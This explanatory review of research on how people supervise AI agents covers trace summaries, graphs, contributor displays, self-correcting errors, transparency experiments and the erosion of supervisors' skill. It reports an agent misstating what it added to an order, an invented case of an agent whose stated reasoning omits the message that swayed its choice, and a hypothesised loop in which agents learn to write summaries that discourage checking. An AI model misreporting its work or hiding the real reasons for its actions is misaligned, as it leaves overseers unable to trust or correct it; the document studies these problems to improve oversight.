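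The researchers acknowledge that the ticks may be partly to blame. They placed a tick wherever the trace listed a requirement as met, even when it was not, so participants who trusted a tick were relying on the agent's own account of its work. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

A working product might do worse, because software would have to produce the requirements, assumptions and highlights that the researchers wrote by hand. But the study may underestimate the checklist's advantage, because many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which would have helped them equally with either interface. Few supervisors would have time to do that. Participants averaged nearly four minutes per answer and still missed almost half of the errors.

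### A graph of the finished run

*From Review to Reuse* reports better results with a graph. Its tool, Trace2Flow, turns the trace of a finished task into a diagram like those people use to build office automations. Boxes stand for operations such as reading a file or classifying a news item, and lines show how the operations depend on each other. The user can edit the diagram and run it again.

Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished tasks in which either the prompt or the agent had introduced an error. They understood the work better and detected more errors with the graph than with only the prompt. Some errors could not be identified from the final output alone.

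This result is compatible with the flowchart's poor showing because the two studies made different comparisons. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the flowchart with other summaries, all of which came with screenshots and the full trace. The Trace2Flow study compared the same users with the tool and with much less information about what the agent had done. A graph can be much better than that limited information and still be a worse summary than a list of requirements.

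The two studies had similar findings about what makes a check succeed. Users of Trace2Flow identified errors mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. A user who only judges whether a graph looks sensible has checked the plan but not the work. Checking the work means, for example, using the graph to find the step that supplied a suspicious number and then opening the original file.

The graph was also useful for repeating a task with changes. Editing it was about as quick and successful as editing the previous prompt. People experienced with workflow software tended to prefer the graph, as did people who only needed a small change.

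Reviewing finished work matters because people often do not watch agents as they run. *From Review to Reuse* cites research by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found that developers seldom monitored coding agents in real time and mostly reviewed the results afterwards. Errors accumulate and become harder to fix when users wait until the end. Asking the user to confirm every step would avoid this but would remove much of the benefit of delegating.

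### Showing which agents contributed

A supervisor who knows which agent supplied a doubtful figure knows whose work to check. Rapp, Feick and colleagues (2026), in *Who Did What?*, tested whether people benefit from seeing which agent supplied what. The study used four specialised agents, for finding ideas, looking up facts, explaining a topic and analysing data, and a fifth for everything else. An orchestrating program chose among them. The language model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

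The researchers first designed ten cartoon avatars to represent different kinds of expertise. A person with a magnifying glass, for example, represented looking up facts. They asked 100 people what each avatar seemed to be good at. Six clearly conveyed a single area of expertise, and the researchers used four of these for the specialised agents.

They then recruited 124 people online and analysed the results of 121. Everyone did four office tasks with one of four versions of the system:

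| Version | What people saw |
|---|---|
| Short text | The names of the agents that had contributed |
| Detailed text | The names and what each agent had done |
| Merged avatar | One answer beside a figure that combined the agents' symbols |
| Separate avatars | A separate answer from each agent, beside its own figure |

People's satisfaction with the explanations, change in trust and workload did not differ significantly between the versions. Each group had about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed small differences.

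Interviews with 20 of the participants were more favourable to the separate avatars. Interviewees said these avatars helped them go straight to the kind of answer they wanted and see that several agents were involved. They mostly regarded the merged avatar as decoration. Some ignored the detailed text, and one was unsure whether it was part of the answer.

The separate avatars may not have caused this, because that version also gave people several answers, while the merged avatar came with only one. People might have distinguished the agents just as well if each answer had had a plain heading. Rapp and colleagues also did not ask participants which agent had done what, so their results show how people felt about the displays but not whether any of them helped people attribute the work correctly.

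Some of the comments are a reason for caution. One participant trusted the system more because "all the angles" agreed, and another took the mention of a specialised agent as confirmation that the information was reliable. But all the agents ran on the same language model, so they could easily share a mistake. If the model has the wrong date for a law, the fact-finding and analysis agents may both repeat it. Three avatars beside three matching answers would then look like independent confirmation. Rapp and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more likely to change their opinions when several agents took the same position.

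Pareek, Govers and Kollerup studied how much of an agent team's internal work people want to see. Participants used five versions of an interface to find information and solve logic problems. The right amount of detail depended on the task, the interface, the person's expertise and how inclined they were to trust AI in general. People also weighed the benefit of seeing more against the effort of reading it.

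This qualitative study shows what people valued but does not measure which version helped them find errors. Letting users choose the level of detail would respect their preferences, but it could leave the least suspicious users with the least information.

### Errors that agents correct themselves

A supervisor who watches a trace live has to decide whether an error needs attention. Duan and colleagues examined 1,259 traces of agents using websites and office software and found 1,403 errors. The agents corrected 725 of these (52 per cent) without help, often within a few steps.

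In one trace, an agent booking a flight mistakenly clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem one step later and reopened the airline's page three steps after that. A supervisor who had intervened immediately would have saved the agent a few steps but caused an interruption.

Three of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, worked on similar tasks in browsers and desktop applications. Together they corrected 55 per cent of their errors, with individual rates ranging from 46 to 66 per cent. GPT-5 corrected 33 per cent, but it did different tasks on the web with different agent software, so its lower rate does not show that it was worse at recovering. All four are older than the best models of late 2026, which may make fewer errors or correct more of them.

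Two language models labelled the errors in each trace, and three researchers checked every label. The researchers counted an error as corrected only if the trace contained evidence that the problem was gone, such as a page in the right state. The agent's own claim to have fixed it was not enough. In 172 of the 725 cases, the agent showed no sign of recognising the error. A supervisor who searched the trace for admissions of a mistake would have missed these errors, and might also miss uncorrected errors that the agent had not recognised.

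Duan and colleagues recommend intervening only when the agent is unlikely to correct its own error. They built a program that uses the task and up to five of the most recent steps to predict whether the agent will recover. It scored 9 per cent higher than the best alternative on a measure that gives equal weight to recovered and unrecovered errors. This relative improvement does not by itself show that the predictions are reliable enough to decide when to call a supervisor.

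The harm from waiting also depends on the error. An agent that types in the wrong field can try again, but one that emails a confidential file to the wrong person cannot take it back, however quickly it detects the mistake. Requiring approval before such actions is safer than predicting whether the agent will recover. No supervisors took part in this research, so it did not test whether people would catch more of the serious errors if software hid the ones that agents were likely to correct.

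### Whether the trace gives the real reason

All these displays depend on the trace being accurate, and a trace can be wrong. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one participant asked the agent to add garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. According to the trace, the agent had added three items, and the participant believed this, but only two were in the basket.

The participant could have discovered this mistake by looking at the basket. It is much harder to discover that an agent's stated reasoning did not lead to its action. A language model writes its reasoning the way it writes all its text, by producing words that are likely to follow what came before. It has learned from many examples of people justifying decisions, so it can write a good justification whether or not the reasons it gives determined the outcome. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several papers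 which warn that models' explanations may not reflect the process that produced their outputs, including *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023).

Researchers can test for this by changing a possible cause and running the agent again, as in the counterfactual tests of robots' behaviour. Suppose an agent has to choose between two suppliers, and another agent has sent it a message that favours supplier B. It chooses B and writes a careful comparison of prices and delivery times. To find out whether the message mattered, researchers could run the task 100 times with the message and 100 times without it. Here are some invented results:

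| | With the message | Without the message |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses B | 80 | 35 |
| Agent chooses B and mentions the message in its reasoning | 10 | – |

The message produced about 45 additional choices of B, assuming it never made the agent switch away from B. But the agent mentioned the message in only 10 runs. So in at least 35 runs, the message changed the decision and the agent left it out of its stated reasoning. The price comparison in those runs could be entirely accurate and still not be the reason the agent chose B.

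Stated reasoning still affects what an agent does because, as the formula for the trace shows, each piece of reasoning joins the record the agent uses to choose its next action. If an agent writes that it should check the supplier's licence, it is more likely to do so. Researchers can measure this influence by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the next action changes. Fidelity is therefore a matter of degree, and may be higher for a long calculation that the agent needs to write down than for a choice it could have made without writing.

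A readable trace can make a supervisor worse at explaining an agent's action. A supervisor who sees only that the agent chose supplier B knows that they don't know why. After reading the comparison in the trace, they will probably say that B was cheaper and faster. In the 35 runs this answer gives the wrong cause, even though an auditor would find that it matched the trace. To stop the agent from choosing B, the supervisor may then correct the price data and leave the message in place.

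Teams add another difficulty because one agent can repeat another's stated reason. If the agent that chose B passes its comparison to the orchestrating agent, the orchestrating agent may faithfully report that the team chose B on price. The agents' traces would then agree, and a contributor display would correctly show who made the choice, but neither would reveal the influence of the original message.

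Summaries, checklists and graphs that software builds from the trace repeat whatever the trace gets wrong. A supervisor can guard against false claims about actions by relying on records that the language model did not write, such as the contents of a basket, a website's response or a file the agent changed. These records show what the agent saw and did, but not which of the things it saw determined its choice.

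Even these records cover only the channels that designers expected agents to use. If two agents leave notes for each other in a shared file, for instance, a panel that shows only their direct messages will make them appear to be working independently.

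## Why transparency can leave supervision no better

A display that gives false reasons can mislead a supervisor, but many experiments have found no benefit even when everything on the screen was correct. Some of these displays do not help, and others have a benefit that the experiments failed to detect.

### Results across studies

Van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 papers published between 2000 and January 2021 and found 17 studies that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. About half of the studies were military. The counts below come from their descriptions of the results.

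| Outcome | Better with transparency | No difference | Worse with transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness (9 studies) | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Accuracy of decisions | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Time to respond to a proposal | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Workload | 4 | All others that reported it | 2 |

(A study counts as better if any of its experiments or measures showed an improvement.)

These counts give a study of 10 people the same weight as one of 176, the smallest and largest samples in the review. They also don't show how large the improvements were. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not combine the results statistically because some studies reported few statistics or none.

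Transparency tended to help when people responded to an agent's proposals (six studies) or supervised an agent and could take over (five studies). The results were unclear when people only watched (six studies).

At least five of the 17 studies involved several vehicles. In three of these, participants judged proposals from a single planning agent. In the other two, which were closely related, they monitored several drones and steered them away from hazards. The more transparent displays showed each drone's flight path or a message about what it could and could not do, such as a request for the operator to control its altitude and speed. In both studies, situation awareness improved and workload fell. This is promising for agent teams, but two studies by the same researchers are limited evidence.

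*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five earlier studies. Some of them are also among the 17, so adding the two sets of counts would count those studies twice. Three of the five measured workload and found no difference. Three measured response time, and only one of these found that people took longer with more information, in one of its two experiments. Only one study, the squad-vehicle experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, measured situation awareness, and it found a benefit from showing predictions.

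Performance usually improved when the display gave the agent's reasoning, but further information had mixed effects. Bhaskara gives these figures for Mercado and colleagues' base-defence experiment:

| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Fullest display | 89% | 81% |

(The first row follows from the published increases.)

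When the plan was right, showing the reasoning was enough, and the extra information in the fullest display helped mainly in catching errors. In a different study by Wright and colleagues, people chose routes for simulated soldiers and a robot while trying to save fuel. They used less fuel when they saw the agent's reasoning, but adding predictions undid part of the saving.

Twelve of the 17 studies in the later review used students or other non-experts. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up experiment by the same team, tested 34 nautical navigators. They interpreted the output of a system that keeps a ship from colliding or running aground, in 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. The four levels of transparency differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions,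 reasoning and input data.

Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload, but they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display showed its reasoning. Complex traffic reduced awareness, increased workload and slowed people down at every level of transparency, except that it no longer reduced their understanding of the system's reasoning when transparency was higher. This is good evidence that transparency can help professionals understand an agent, but the navigators were asked to interpret the system's output, so it does not show whether they would have made better decisions at sea.

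### Information the supervisor already had

A display cannot improve a supervisor's knowledge by repeating what they already know. In one study that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people supervised a robot in a maze and put it back on course when it strayed. One version of the robot reported what it saw and did, such as turning right because there was an obstacle on the left. Another added that it was turning to avoid a collision. People could easily have guessed this, and the addition did not change their situation awareness or performance. Their workload increased, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. The reasons RoboLeader gave had similarly little effect once the map showed the hazards on both routes.

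Researchers can check for this problem before running an experiment by giving people the sparse display and asking them the questions that the fuller one is meant to answer. If people already answer 95 per cent correctly, the fuller display can hardly improve their accuracy. It may still save time, as the Recommender's calculations did, but then the experiment should measure time.

### Too little time to read

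The navigators' extra reading time would hardly matter if they had ten minutes to change course, but it could cancel out the benefit of understanding the system better if they had 30 seconds. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues advise developers to be careful about using these displays in time-critical work.

The drawback is clearer in nuclear power. *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale plant simulator. In the first two, the displays showed what individual controllers and other automatic components were doing. Crews responded faster to problems, detected more of them and reported less workload. In the third, software carried out whole procedures, such as starting up the reactor, and separate screens showed its activity. Crews with these screens detected fewer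 deviations in the process and checked less of the system's information.

The screens may have drawn attention away from the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that crews lacked the capacity to monitor both the plant and the software, and that the separate displays made this worse. But the third experiment also changed the kind of automation, so it does not show that the separate screens were the cause.

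Collecting the information can cost time too, as with the sharper pictures in the casualty search.

### Reasons that people understand but do not check

A supervisor can understand an explanation just by reading it, but to check it they need evidence that could show it to be wrong, such as a clear video of what a drone is following.

People may also check less when they have more information. In one experiment in the review, airline pilots evaluated software that recommended where to land when an aircraft could not reach its destination. The pilots did less to verify its plans when the software was more transparent. This could be efficient if the display contained everything they needed, but it would be dangerous if the display and the plan shared an error.

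*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing coding agents, suggests that supervisors can check a great deal and still miss a defect. The participants ran tests and looked at the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Suppose an agent writes a program that merges two customer lists, and the program accidentally deletes people who share a name. The supervisor could run ten tests, see them all pass, and miss the problem because no two customers in the test data had the same name.

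Participants detected far more defects in some tasks than in others, but their confidence hardly varied, so they evidently could not tell when they had checked enough. A record of their activity would have been no better guide, because it would have shown a conscientious supervisor running many tests. Showing which requirements nobody has tested might help more. But this depends on somebody having listed the right requirements, and a summary of checks can also create false confidence, as the linked checklist may have done.

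### More agreement with right and wrong outputs alike

Explanations can increase overreliance even while they improve accuracy. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with some experience of AI to audit a program that detects cyberattacks on drones. Each person judged 20 alerts, of which the program had classified 14 correctly and 6 incorrectly. The researchers chose the alerts so that the program's confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

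A third of the participants saw only the program's verdict. Another third had a dashboard that showed, for instance, which measurements had most influenced the verdict and what would have changed it. The rest could get the same information by asking a chatbot. Participants recorded a decision before using the interface and another afterwards, which allowed Nguyen and colleagues to calculate two measures:

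- *Appropriate self-reliance* covers the alerts where the person was right at first and the program was wrong. It is the share of these on which the person kept the right answer.
- *Appropriate AI reliance* covers the alerts where the person was wrong at first and the program was right. It is the share of these on which the person switched to the program's answer.

| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
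|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the program | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Appropriate AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Appropriate self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Accuracy rose even though people gave up more of their own right answers, because the program was right more often than it was wrong. Here is an invented example of one person's 20 alerts:

| First answer | Alerts | Right in the end without an explanation | Right in the end with an explanation |
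|---|---|---|---|
| Program right, person right | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Program right, person wrong | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Program wrong, person right | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Program wrong, person wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 13 (65%) | 14 (70%) |

The explanation makes this person more likely to side with the program. They get two more questions right when the program is right and one fewer when it is wrong. Their accuracy rises by five points, but their appropriate self-reliance falls from two thirds to one third.

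A participant who accepted all 20 verdicts without checking them would have scored 0.70. Participants who saw only the verdict scored lower, those with the chatbot scored about the same, and those with the dashboard scored slightly higher.

If each decision was simply to accept or reject the verdict, the averages also show where the improvement came from. As before, let *H* be the share of right verdicts that people accept and *F* the share of wrong ones. Since 70 per cent of the verdicts were right,

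agreement = 0.7*H* + 0.3*F*, and accuracy = 0.7*H* + 0.3(1 − *F*).

Solving these equations gives the following results:

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted (*H*) | 76% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (*F*) | 70% | 70% | 80% |

On this calculation, neither interface helped people catch more of the program's errors. Accuracy rose only because people accepted more of its correct verdicts. People with the dashboard gave up more of their own correct answers than people who saw only the verdict, but both groups caught as many errors overall. Other dashboard users must therefore have rejected wrong verdicts that they had first accepted.

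The evidence that the chatbot caused more overreliance than the dashboard is weaker. Nguyen and colleagues tested the three groups together, not in pairs. With 19 people in each group, the difference in self-reliance between the dashboard and the chatbot is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The published test statistics for reliance also look too large for groups of this size. For self-reliance, a rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations gives about 10, where the paper reports 38, though the difference between the three groups would still be significant. For appropriate AI reliance, the same calculation gives about 1.5 instead of the reported 11, and the difference would no longer be significant.

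Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the program's verdict easier to accept. This is plausible, but participants rated their trust in the two interfaces almost equally (4.23 for the chatbot and 4.20 for the dashboard). Whatever the cause, a team that measured only accuracy would have concluded that both interfaces improved oversight.

### No useful action to take

Results were unclear when people only watched an agent, which may be partly because they could do nothing useful with the information. In some of those studies, participants watched a self-driving vehicle or a robot in an infantry squad and had no way to intervene. The display could improve their understanding but not help them correct the agent.

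In practice, supervisors can usually correct some errors but not others. If a display raises the share of errors that the supervisor notices from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and they can still correct a share *a* of what they notice, the share of errors they correct rises by

*a*(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

Suppose a display raises the share of errors a supervisor notices from 40 to 80 per cent. If the supervisor can correct nine in ten of the errors they notice, they will correct 36 more in every 100 errors. If they can correct only one in ten, they will correct 4 more. A small experiment would probably not detect the second gain, even though the display had greatly improved people's understanding. In that case, giving the supervisor more time or authority would be better than adding more information.

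### Effects that an experiment can miss

A result of "no significant difference" can also mean that the experiment was too small. Suppose 18 people each use two displays, and researchers compare each person's two scores. Let *d* be the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. To have an 80 per cent chance (80 per cent power) of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the experiment needs a true effect of about

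*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) / √18 = 0.66.

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 is the margin above it that gives 80 per cent power. Having to estimate the standard deviation from only 18 people raises the figure to about 0.7.

Patel and colleagues also had 18 participants, but they scored points in pairs. With only nine pairs, the study could reliably detect an effect on points only if it was about 1.1 standard deviations or larger.

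If the true effect were only 0.43 standard deviations, the figure Tatasciore and colleagues used for planning, a paired comparison of 18 people would detect it about 40 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 45 people. A significant difference in a study of 18 people is likely to exaggerate a small effect, because the observed difference has to be at least 0.5 standard deviations to be significant.

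Other features of an experiment can also hide a benefit:

- If the task is easy, people do well without help, as they did when they watched only three robots without alerts.
- If the agent makes few errors, the total score hides improvements in catching them even more than it did with RoboLeader. When 10 per cent of its outputs are wrong, a display that helps people catch 20 percentage points more of the errors raises overall accuracy by only 2 points.
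- Novices may not know enough to judge whether a reason is sound. They could also benefit more than experts from a display that does part of the work, so results from students may be too low or too high.
- In a short session, people may still be learning how to use the display when the experiment ends.
- A measure can miss an effect that another one detects. In a helicopter study that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, transparency improved situation awareness when researchers asked people about the situation, but not when people rated their own awareness.

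Increasing the number of errors makes differences easier to detect but the task less realistic. People who find an error in every third output will stay more alert than a supervisor who sees one a week. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) similarly criticize research on oversight for relying heavily on theory and on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. They add that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems in their actual work.

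Small, short experiments can miss harm as well as benefit. An hour-long laboratory study cannot show whether supervisors get bored after a month or whether, after a year, they have lost the knowledge they need to catch mistakes.

### Whether supervising agents erodes skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this long-term harm is already happening. Theirs is a position paper, and its argument runs as follows:

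1. Agents produce more material than a person can follow and repeatedly ask for approval, so people stop paying close attention to what they approve.
2. People who leave the underlying work to agents get less practice at it and lose some of the skill they need to judge the results.
3. They therefore approve more bad results.
4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage checking.

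Mitchell and colleagues agree that better transparency is part of the solution, but not enough on its own. They believe heavy use of agents wears down the attention and skill people need for explanations to work. An explanation can also be wrong, or fix the agent's answer in someone's mind before they have formed their own. No interface can make up for the fatigue of a long session.

The evidence for the first step is the strongest, and includes the research behind the automation conundrum. Mitchell and colleagues also cite Dhanorkar and colleagues, in whose study experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The study shows that people take shortcuts, but they might have taken the same shortcuts when they first used the agent.

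The evidence for lost skill is less direct. An observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies raised concerns that their own skills had declined. The study is relevant because the doctors were doing their normal work, but other changes over the same period could have contributed to any decline. The doctors also performed the procedure themselves with help from AI, rather than supervising an agent.

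Another study recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays and found lower connectivity between brain regions when they used a language model. People who get help with a task can be expected to do less of the thinking, and a difference during the task does not show a lasting loss. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence. They also cite personal accounts by people who found reviewing an agent's work dull or noticed their own skills slipping. These accounts show that the problem exists, but not how common it is or whether those people miss more errors than they used to.

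None of this evidence tests the central claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. The fourth step is also a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as a potential feedback loop. Researchers could test the claim directly by following two groups of supervisors for six months, with only one group regularly doing the underlying task without AI. They would plant the same kinds of error in the agents' work at the beginning and end. If only the group without practice caught fewer errors at the end, that would be good evidence of skill loss.

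Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors as a routine check, along with breaks, job rotation and regular unaided practice. They also suggest having people record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, but this may not be enough on its own. Nguyen and colleagues' participants recorded a decision before they used the chatbot, and still gave up most of their right answers when the chatbot was wrong. The experiment had no comparison group that skipped this step, though, so recording a decision first may still have reduced overreliance.

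### What new interface features could not fix

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant on the course helped 159 students with their exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to review at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and comment on how it should have behaved.

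After six weeks, the tutors described the work as repetitive. They did not know whether their comments had any effect, and they were unsure what the assistant was supposed to do. In week 9, the researchers made six changes at once:

- Tutors could filter conversations, for example by length.
- They could save a conversation for later.
- They received comments on their own feedback.
- They could share conversations with the other tutors.
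- They could send a message to a student.
- The researchers revised the assistant's instructions once, based on the tutors' earlier feedback, so that it would give shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

Tutors used the new version for about three weeks. They especially liked the filter, which let them concentrate on more interesting conversations, and the sharing feature, which gave them a sense of community. Their ratings of how well they understood and mastered the work rose in seven of the eight cases. But they were still unsure whether their comments mattered and had no agreed standard for a good response. One tutor noticed that they had judged the same kind of behaviour in opposite ways in two conversations.

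Faas and colleagues conclude that these remaining problems were not interface problems. For the tutors' impact, this is almost true by definition. The lecturer had decided to check the quality of the feedback before letting it change the assistant, so the feedback took effect only once. A display could have told the tutors this, but it could not have made their feedback change the assistant more often. If every week's feedback had changed the assistant, showing the tutors its answers before and after each change might have reduced their doubts, but the study did not test this.

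The study provides weaker evidence about the features that tutors liked. It had only eight tutors, no comparison group and no statistical tests. The changes all came at once, near the end of term, when the tutors' other work was probably increasing. Nobody measured whether tutors found more of the assistant's mistakes. A filter that makes reviewing more interesting could lead tutors to skip dull conversations that contain serious errors.

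The lack of an agreed standard affects measurement as well as morale, because researchers can count correct rejections only if they know which outputs are wrong. If one tutor thinks a hint gives away too much and another thinks it is just right, showing both of them the assistant's reasoning will not settle the disagreement. Someone responsible for the course has to decide how much help students should get.
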